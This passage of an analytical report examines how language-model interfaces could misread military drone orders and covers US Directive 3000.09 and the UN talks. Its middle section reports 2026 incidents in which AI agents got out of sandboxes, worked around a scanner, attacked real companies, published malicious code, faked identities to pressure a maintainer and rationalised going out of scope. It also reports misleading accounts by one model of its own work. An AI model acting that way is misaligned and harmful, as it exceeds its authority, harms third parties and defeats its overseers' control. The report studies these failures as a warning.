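The guarantee weakens in battle because it assumes that new orders resemble the calibration orders. Developers will probably collect those in exercises, from rested people who use agreed place names and have a working radio. In combat, voices change, units lose vehicles and replace leaders, and people invent names for places as they go. Suppose 30% of the orders in a battle are of a kind that the calibration set didn't contain. The 90% still applies to the other 70%, but nothing applies to the new kind. In the worst case, the software would keep the correct reading for only

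0.7 × 0.9 = 63%

of all orders. If it kept the correct reading for 60% of the new kind, the overall figure would be 81%, and the miss rate would have almost doubled from 10% to 19%. The software would give no sign of this, because it would still apply the same threshold.

Recalibrating during the campaign would help, but somebody would have to record what each commander meant. Relying on corrections alone would make the system look more accurate than it is, since commanders correct only the mistakes they notice.

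Jamming can also prevent a drone from asking its commander for clarification. Breaking Defense notes that the Orchestrator must adapt its plan to new information without stopping to ask for instructions. The software should therefore resolve the likely questions before launch and have a cautious default for the rest. For the bridge order, a sensible default is to keep watching with weapons off. This could leave the platoon without fire support when it needs it, so the commander should know about the default before the platoon starts to cross.

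### Tests on ambiguous commands

Recent robot tests suggest that asking at the right time is still difficult. Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) built *AmbiK*, a set of 1,000 ambiguous instructions for a kitchen robot, each paired with a clear version of the same task. The pairs are useful because a robot that always asks would do well on the ambiguous half and badly on the clear half. Existing methods, including KnowNo, did poorly. The instructions and kitchen descriptions are all text, so the test leaves out the hearing and vision errors that a real robot would also make.

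*REI-Bench* (Jiang, Zhou and Yang, 2025) studied vague references, such as calling an object "it" or relying on something said earlier. Robot planners built on language models succeeded much less often when references were vague, mostly because their plans left out a needed object. Rewriting the instruction in clear terms before planning helped. An orchestrator could do the same and show the rewritten order to the commander, who could then check the text the planner uses.

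The 2026 tests of software agents on incomplete instructions, described earlier, support the same conclusion. But a drone fleet, unlike a machine in a kitchen or a code repository, has to work while its surroundings change and an enemy may be jamming its radio.

Military demonstrations have so far shown that the interfaces are easy to use. Strachan lists several working systems that accept natural language, including the US Army's Joint Understanding and Dialogue Interface, which infers a soldier's intent from speech, and Anura, a commercial voice interface for drones from Primordial Labs. Breaker says that a soldier with less than 30 minutes' training controlled a swarm through a Boxer's ordinary headset while doing a crew commander's normal work. Defense News does not report how many orders were misread. Trials on the vehicle are due in mid-2027.

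The Orchestrator contest could supply better evidence if its organisers gave every entrant the same pairs of clear and ambiguous orders, then published how often the software acted on a wrong reading without asking and how often it asked needlessly. The test would have to be large, because a system that silently misreads one order in 100 has a 61% chance of getting through 50 orders without such a mistake. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 orders with no silent misreadings. A person familiar with the Pentagon's talks with AI companies asked, in Axios, whether even a one-in-a-million chance of unpredictable behaviour would be acceptable. Showing a rate that low by testing alone would take about three million orders without a failure.

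## AI agents that acted outside their instructions in 2026

There seems to be no public case of a language model misreading a military order and carrying it out, though armed forces may have such cases in classified records. The closest public evidence comes from civilian AI agents, which are language models that use software tools for many steps without a person directing each one. This evidence is only an analogy, because the people who ran these agents typed their instructions without time pressure or enemy interference. Several of the tasks were hacking exercises, so the agents had been told to attack something from the start.

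The incidents had different causes, and most had more than one. In one, the agent had two conflicting instructions and followed the wrong one. In others, the operators told the agent something false about its surroundings, or the agent went past a limit it had noted in its own reasoning.

### Slack or GitHub

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI tested it on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The contest's instructions tell entrants to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model found a better training method and submitted it on GitHub, after taking about an hour to get past the restrictions of its sandbox, an isolated environment meant to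 block outside access.

The model's first mistake was to give text in its working material priority over an order from its operators, much as agents in the terminal tests described earlier obeyed irrelevant instructions they came across. It may also have forgotten the order, since OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs. But neither explanation accounts for the hour it spent on the sandbox. A blocked route is evidence that the operator doesn't want anyone to take it, so the misreading became a scope error.

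OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record entries cite it, including one by a rival company's model, Claude Opus 4.7. The disclosure did little harm in this case, but OpenAI could not undo it.

In another task, the same model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the evaluation's server. When a scanner blocked the attempt, the model worked around the scanner and reported this in its comments to the user. OpenAI paused internal access to the model, built new tests from these failures and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can halt a session. In replays of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on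 its machine. The command did no damage because it timed out, but that is a poor reason to consider it minor. On a computer that flies a drone, such a command could stop the navigation software.

### Agents told that they were in a simulation

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) concerns capture-the-flag exercises, in which a hacker has to break into another machine and retrieve hidden data. According to the models' prompts, the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the exercises. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look.

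| Model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name; took credentials and reached several hundred rows of live data | Its reasoning recognised that the company was real, but it continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed; used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | The public registry removed the package after about an hour |
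| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It stopped after its reasoning concluded that the target was real |

Anthropic found three breaches in late July by searching 141,006 evaluation runs, after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The earliest of the three dated from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had noticed nothing. In August Anthropic found a fourth breach, from January, which its first search had missed.

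The people running the exercise made a state error. Their order to attack whatever held the flag would have been right on a closed network, but the network was open. Opus 4.7 then made a reference error when it took the fictional company's name to refer to a real company.

Anthropic at first judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because the models had acted on what the prompt told them. It revised this judgment in a later, much longer assessment, which found that the models' reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them continue and that they pursued the task recklessly.

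The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. In its written reasoning during the incident, the model clearly identified only about 1% of the pieces as signs of the real internet, called 72% part of the simulation, and did not address the question for the rest.

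The researchers also restarted the run from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package, and added signs that the network was real. The share of restarts in which the model reasoned that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. It mostly stopped only when the researchers told it plainly that its actions were affecting the real internet.

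The Navy's experts thought that officers on *Vincennes* had fitted new reports to the attack they expected. The model's reasoning shows a similar pattern, although the causes may be quite different. The incident would not have happened without the false statement in the prompt, but that statement doesn't fully explain it.

Even Mythos 5's own estimates would not have justified the plan. When researchers asked it mid-run for the probability that its target was real, it answered 5%. When they asked why it was proceeding, it lowered the figure to 1–2% or less. By the first section's rule, a 5% chance of hitting a real system justifies acting without asking only if the harm would be less than 20 times as bad as having to ask. At 1%, the limit is 100 times. The harm from publishing malicious code where anybody can install it surely exceeds both limits.

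The internal research model stopped its attack in the original run, but continued it in most of the runs that researchers restarted from the same stage. These experiments are limited because they begin in the middle of a run that has already gone wrong, and because other language models graded most of the answers. Anthropic was also investigating its own products, so it has given METR, an independent evaluation organisation, access to the transcripts and staff for a separate review.

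### Limits that nobody wrote down

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar incident in the same month. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs.

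In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and ended all the runs within an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm.

The prompt named the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that they could not. But OpenAI points out in its own account that nobody told the agents what they were allowed to do with the internet access. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the limits. The faulty prompt can't be the whole cause, because agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

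AISI had not thought it necessary to forbid deception explicitly because the models had alignment training, which is meant to make them behave acceptably. A human security tester would have known without being told that the exercise didn't include lying to strangers, an unstated expectation that Pigeau and McCann call implicit intent.

### A model withdrawn before release

In September OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation, or on how it reported its work to the user. OpenAI's own testers found the problem, and the known consequence was the cancelled launch.

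Press accounts of OpenAI's decision to pause the release of GPT-6.1 Astra all draw on one Wall Street Journal report. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued without asking for permission and used outside tools when this was unsafe. The accounts don't describe the tasks or how often this happened, so outsiders can't tell whether the model misjudged its limits or disregarded them.

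The inaccurate reports would matter more to a commander than the cancelled launch, because a commander who can't see the drones has only the software's reports of where they went and what they did. If those reports are wrong, the commander will base the next order on false information.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model had become better at finishing difficult tasks, but OpenAI found it hard to keep that persistence while holding the model within its permitted scope. Armed forces will face the same trade-off, because a drone that stops at the first obstacle is of little use. OpenAI has since built GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Those results measure how well the model attacks, not whether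 it stays within its limits.

### The 29.2% test

Before the release of the earlier GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested how often it would attack software outside the scope of a security exercise. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the whole test ran in simulation, so no live system was at risk, and that AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity. AISI counted the runs in which the model completed a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people install.

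| Model | Runs with a completed attack | Asked for permission |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | Often |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | Never |
| GPT-5.5 | None | Never |

GPT-5.5 had fewer runs, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. In another version of the test, AISI's instructions limited the exercise to a list of local systems, but GPT-6 Astra still completed an attack in a few runs. In some runs, its reasoning included a statement that an action was out of scope, followed by a reason to go ahead, such as that the action was harmless or that nobody had expressly forbidden it.

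The models had already been ordered to hack something, and the filters they would normally run with were off, so the result does not show that a command system built on this model would exceed three orders in ten. AISI's main caution is that a model may act differently once it detects signs of a simulation. This could raise the rate, if the model attacks more freely because nothing is real, or lower it, if the model behaves better because somebody may be watching.

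The rate also applies to a whole run, which may include a great many decisions. If each of k decisions has an independent chance r of leading to an out-of-scope attack, the chance of at least one in the run is

P = 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

If a run has 100 decisions, P = 29.2% implies that r is about 0.35%. If it has 1,000, r is about 0.035%. Both lengths are plausible, since Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions in its incident. For a drone order that needs five decisions, the chance of exceeding the order would be 1.7% at the higher value of r and 0.17% at the lower. Neither percentage is a forecast, because real decisions aren't independent and an agent told to watch a bridge has different opportunities to exceed its orders than one in a hacking exercise.

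AISI counted completed attacks, so a model could score zero because it tried and failed, or gave up early. OpenAI observed that its older models usually stopped when they met a barrier. Some of the gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra may therefore reflect differences in skill and persistence rather than restraint. Counting attempts would help to separate these factors.

In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ranks the models the other way round, saying that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Its evidence includes a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding agent, Codex. Both results may be right, because a model can behave better on everyday coding and still do worse on a hard hacking task where it keeps looking for a way through. A command system would need a test on its own orders, including some that the software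 can't carry out within the limits.

### Asking, and who answers

The software and kitchen-robot benchmarks described earlier mostly test whether a model can find missing information or ask for it. In the 2026 incidents, the agents often knew how to finish the task but lacked permission.

GPT-6 Astra's habit of asking for permission made little difference in AISI's test, though it looks like an improvement over the two older models. An automated reply told the model to use its best judgement, and the model sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

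Under the first section's rule, a question is worth asking only if whoever answers might catch a mistake. If every request gets the same automatic reply, asking can't reveal a mistake, so it is worthless. Asking can even do harm, because the record will show that the agent asked and received an answer.

A commander might also say "Use your judgement." To a company commander, this means freedom to act within the intent statement and the rules of engagement. Software that receives such a reply should treat its existing limits as unchanged. An approval to fire should name the target and the action.

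When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm, Anthropic's researchers asked why it was continuing. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7% of these cases, and in 56% it withdrew the admission and said its surroundings were certainly simulated. By contrast, Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An operator who suspects that an agent has gone too far should therefore tell it what is wrong, or stop it, before asking it to explain itself.

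### What changes in a command system

A military operator may have less time to stop an agent than the civilian operators had. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training reached a public chatbot although it was supposed to work offline. Mint reports that a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour would cover 25 kilometres before the alarm and about 250 more before the stop.

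AISI and OpenAI could end a session whenever they chose, but a commander whose radio link is jammed can't stop a drone or answer its question. The drone's software therefore has to treat silence as a refusal for any action that needs permission. Military errors are also harder to reverse. The registry deleted the malicious package within an hour, but nobody can undo a missile strike on the wrong building.

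False information is also more likely. Nobody meant to deceive the Claude models, but an enemy has reason to feed a drone false positions or messages. Armed forces also use the same equipment in exercises and in war, which makes the error in Anthropic's prompts easy to repeat. If only a line of text that says "exercise" distinguishes the two, a mistake in that line could send live weapons at real people. A physical barrier, such as inert ammunition, works regardless of what the software outputs.

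Monitoring has to allow for explanations that are persuasive but wrong. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify everything as simulated. Its live monitors, which can block an action, reliably detected such behaviour. A check that compares a drone's position and its weapon's aim point with the order's limits doesn't depend on the model's explanation.

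Other features of military systems reduce the risk. A translator that can output only "move", "hold" and "watch" cannot create a fake identity or publish a software package, though it can still send a drone to the wrong bridge. Short battery life also helps. The four Anthropic incidents came from runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours, during which the models could try one route after another. A small drone with 50 minutes of battery has far fewer chances to go wrong. But a fleet that rotates its drones can keep a mission going for days, and the software directing it can run the whole time.

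Soldiers also train with their equipment and learn standard ways to give orders, which should make their instructions clearer than a casual user's, but the specialists at Anthropic and AISI still left out limits that seemed obvious to them. In American intent statements, outcomes to avoid were likewise the part that commanders included least often. Training would help most if commanders practised writing those outcomes down and then saw in a simulator what the software does when they leave one out.

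## What the rules require: US Directive 3000.09 and the UN talks on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also sets rules for the interface between a weapon and the people who command it. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input once somebody activates them, and semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected. It bans neither kind, though Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) noted that the policy had grown from 15 pages in its 2012 version to 24.

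The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) dates the memorandum to 5 June, which put the deadline at 3 September. The firm thinks the update could bring a major change in policy. No updated text appears to be public, so what follows describes the 2023 version.

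### What the interface must do

Under Directive 3000.09, designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor it. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official was describing current systems, so both accounts may be accurate.

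The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, for instance by clearly showing which actions they have to take and which the system will take. It must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

For the order in the Orchestrator section, "Cover the bridge until second platoon is across," meeting the first requirement means the screen should at least tell the commander whether the drones will watch or shoot. A display of each drone's battery, radio link and weapon setting would probably satisfy the requirement for feedback on status, even if nothing on the screen showed that the software had chosen the wrong bridge. A spoken "weapons off" shouldn't be the only way to switch functions off, because the robotic mule's speech recogniser missed "stop" more often than any other command, whereas a physical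 switch works in any noise.

The phrase "trained operators" would also seem to include a brigade commander who speaks to an armed fleet through a headset, because the directive defines an operator as anyone who operates a platform or weapon system. The military services must certify that operators have been trained in the system's capabilities and in exercising judgment over the use of force, so half an hour's practice with the headset is unlikely to be enough.

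The directive also requires a weapon to complete an engagement within a period and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. A drone whose radio link is jammed can't get that input, so it must stop firing. The rule covers only engagements, so the drone could keep watching the bridge.

### When a misread order is a failure

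The directive defines an unintended engagement as force used against people or things that the commander or operator did not mean to be "targets of U.S. military operations". The term includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent permit.

If the software transcribes "north" as "south" and the drones destroy the wrong truck, that is clearly an unintended engagement. The case is less clear if it transcribes "watch" as "attack" and the drones destroy an enemy tank. The commander didn't want the tank attacked, but enemy tanks are generally targets of US operations. If the commander wanted covering fire and the drones only watched, nobody used force, so there was no unintended engagement even if the platoon lost soldiers as a result.

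The directive's term "failure" covers that last case. It means an actual or perceived loss of intended functionality, or a system's inability to perform as intended or designed. The directive lists example causes, which apply to a spoken order as follows.

| Cause in the directive | How it could affect the bridge order |
|---|---|
| Human error | The commander names the wrong platoon |
| Faulty human-machine interaction | The software takes "cover" as permission to fire, and the commander doesn't notice |
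| Malfunctions | The microphone cuts out |
| Communications degradation | The word "until" is lost |
| Software coding errors | The program confuses kilometres with nautical miles |
| Enemy cyber-attacks or infiltration of the supply chain | Somebody tampers with the language model before delivery |
| Jamming, spoofing, decoys and other enemy actions | False position reports show the platoon already across |
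| Unanticipated situations on the battlefield | Engineers have built a second bridge that isn't on the map |

A language model that picks the most likely interpretation and gets it wrong may have no coding error. It has worked as designed but not as intended, and failing in either way is enough to meet the definition.

### Does translation software fall under the directive?

The companies whose bids use OpenAI's model describe it as a translator with no authority over weapons. The directive excludes unarmed platforms and anything that isn't a weapon system, a term it leaves the Pentagon's dictionary to define. So a company could argue that a program that turns speech into digital commands is ordinary office software. That argument is weak if the commands go to an armed drone, because the directive explicitly regulates a weapon's human-machine interface, and the translator is part of it.

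The exclusion applies to a wholly unarmed fleet, even if a misread order sends a drone to the wrong village and artillery then fires on what the drone reports. In a mixed fleet, whether the directive seems to apply could depend on whether the nearest free drone carries a weapon. The sensible reading is that the directive covers any translator that can give orders to an armed vehicle.

The orders the software is meant to accept determine how closely senior officials examine it. A semi-autonomous weapon may carry out "Strike the truck at the north crossing" because the order names an individual target. "Destroy any tank that crosses the bridge" doesn't select a specific target, because the directive counts a particular formation of tanks as a selected group but not a type of tank. A fleet built to carry out the second order is an autonomous weapon, so three senior officials must approve it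 before formal development and three before fielding, even if most of its orders name individual targets.

A fleet needs no senior review if an operator supervises it and it defends itself against equipment rather than people. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in urgent cases.

A more serious gap is that a fleet can skip the senior review even if it depends on software to translate an operator's target selection correctly. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous, and so is exempt, if its makers intend it to attack only what an operator selects. One wrong word in the translation would still send the fleet to attack something nobody selected. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need an update. A useful update would require senior review wherever a language model passes a target to a weapon without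 a person checking it.

### Who must test it

The military service that develops the system, or Special Operations Command, has the main duty. The undersecretary for research oversees the standards for tests during development, and the Pentagon's operational test office oversees the standards for realistic trials. The chief digital and AI officer issues guidance on testing AI.

A reorganisation is now changing who does the testing. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that a memorandum of 30 September 2026 set out a path to a new command for autonomous warfare. The article lists the unmanned-systems office involved in the Orchestrator contest as responsible for development testing, and a joint task force as responsible for operational testing, training and deployment. The task force will know how soldiers use the equipment,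 but it will also be judging systems that it wants to deploy, which makes the independent test office more important.

The tests must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and they must include analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior". For a voice interface, this should mean testing orders with battle noise, jammed links and false messages in the model's input. Testers must also confirm that the algorithms can be reprogrammed quickly with new data.

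Testing continues after the first operational trials. When developers change the system, testers must check that its critical safety features still work, which matters for language models because an update that improves the reading of "cover" could worsen the reading of "hold". Each new operating state needs its own tests, and a change in how the system moves between states may require testing the whole system again. Suppose each of five drones can be idle, moving, watching or attacking. The fleet then has

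4⁵ = 1,024 states

and 1,024², or about a million, pairs of starting and ending states. If an update lets the drones jam radios as well, there are 3,125 states and nearly ten million pairs. The directive calls for simulation whenever feasible, and numbers like these leave little alternative.

### No permitted rate of misread orders

The directive doesn't specify how often a system may misread an order. A system's makers must reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives, and the directive states that this doesn't mean never engaging a target. The undersecretary for research must oversee work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but the directive gives no figures. It does require the standard of testing to match the potential consequences of a mistake, and the first section's rule for asking questions follows the same principle.

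An example shows what officials would have to decide. Let n be the number of weapon orders a week, m the share the software misreads and c the share of misreadings that people catch. The number that get through each week is

u = n × m × (1 − c)

If commanders give 100 weapon orders a week, the software misreads 1% of them and people catch 90% of the mistakes, about five misread orders a year will go uncaught. Hardly anyone would accept that if each one led to an attack on the wrong target. Reducing the number to one every ten years with the same checking would require a misreading rate of about 0.02%. Showing with 95% confidence that the software meets that rate would take roughly 15,600 test orders without a misreading.

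Each weapon could have its own limit on error rates, measured in realistic noise. A single limit may not suit every system, because an error rate acceptable for a drone that lays smoke would be far too high for one that fires missiles, and a rate measured on a quiet range may not hold in combat. Without any limit, two reviewers could reach opposite conclusions from the same test results while both following the directive.

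### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Its members decide by consensus, so a few states can block an agreement that most want. A draft that the treaty's expert group discussed in 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", while the US directive requires only judgment. The difference would matter to a commander who makes a careful decision and then loses contact with the drones, because he has exercised judgment but no longer has control.

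In 2026 the expert group finished a report with "elements for an instrument", according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots wanted the November review conference to allow one year to negotiate a binding protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

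*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the UN conference, which ended early on 21 November, gave experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called it a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had backed negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before.

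By 2023 the United States, Australia, China, India, Iran, Israel, South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United Kingdom had resisted negotiating a binding treaty, according to the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic. The argument for relying on existing law is that it already covers every weapon. Commanders must distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions, whether they use a rifle or a drone fleet. The US directive also requires a legal review of each system. Supporters can add that a treaty written around today's technology might soon be out of date and would achieve little if the main military powers stayed out.

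This position is weak because each state checks its own weapons, usually in secret. According to a 2019 US congressional report cited by Human Rights Watch (2023), no weapon was known to have gone through the directive's senior review. A Pentagon official asked about this in 2023 would not comment on individual systems. A president can also order a new version of the directive within 90 days, as happened in June, but changing a treaty requires other governments to agree.

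The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the others. The ban on unpredictable weapons might rule out a language model that interprets the same order differently after a small change in wording. The ban on targeting people would prohibit the drones at the bridge from picking out and shooting approaching soldiers by themselves, even if they had interpreted the order correctly.

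Neither ban would cover every misread order. Human Rights Watch describes autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets through sensor processing rather than human input. If a commander names a truck but the software misreads the order and sends the drone the wrong target, the drone is still acting on human input. The new instrument would need a rule on interfaces to cover such errors.

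### Who answers for a misread order

Suppose the software treats "cover" as permission to fire, and a drone destroys a civilian lorry near the bridge. The commander gave the order, chose to use the system and could have said "watch only". Under the directive, people who authorise, direct or operate such weapons must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war. It also holds Pentagon personnel responsible for their use of AI. The case against the commander is strongest if the screen showed "weapons on" and he approved it, and much weaker if it showed only the words he had spoken, because they were correct.

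An operator supervising the drones may be the last person able to see where a weapon is pointing and stop it, which is a good reason to hold the operator responsible for ignoring a clear warning. But an operator watching 40 drones may have only seconds to notice, and if the commander speaks directly to the fleet, there may be no separate operator.

The developer decides what the software does with an ambiguous verb and when it asks a question. A bad default can cause the same accident in every unit that uses the product, and a commander can't remove it by being careful. A Pentagon instruction in force since 8 September 2026 already holds developers fully accountable for the security, functionality and integrity of code that AI writes or modifies, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The instruction doesn't settle who is accountable when code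 without defects misreads an order.

Developers can reply that they don't control how the military uses their product. NSPM-11 strengthens that reply, because it is meant to stop companies from disabling an AI system the military depends on, or from materially changing it without government approval. A company that discovers a dangerous fault after delivery may have to ask permission to fix it. If it reports the fault and the Pentagon keeps using the software, most of the responsibility should pass to the Pentagon.

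The state has the broadest responsibility because it bought and tested the weapon, decided how much risk was acceptable and sent it into battle. Under international law it also answers for the conduct of its armed forces, so a victim's family shouldn't have to prove whether the microphone, the model or the commander's wording caused the error. But officials may be less careful if the treasury pays for their mistakes. After the Kunduz strike, the US military disciplined 16 people but prosecuted nobody.

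The state should therefore answer to the victims in every case, while individual blame should depend on who could have noticed the misreading and prevented the attack. Investigators need good records to determine who that was. The directive requires technology that the relevant personnel can audit, and the September instruction requires teams to record which AI models and versions they used to generate or test software. For a spoken order, the record should also include the audio, the possible interpretations the software generated, and the screen the commander saw when approving the order.
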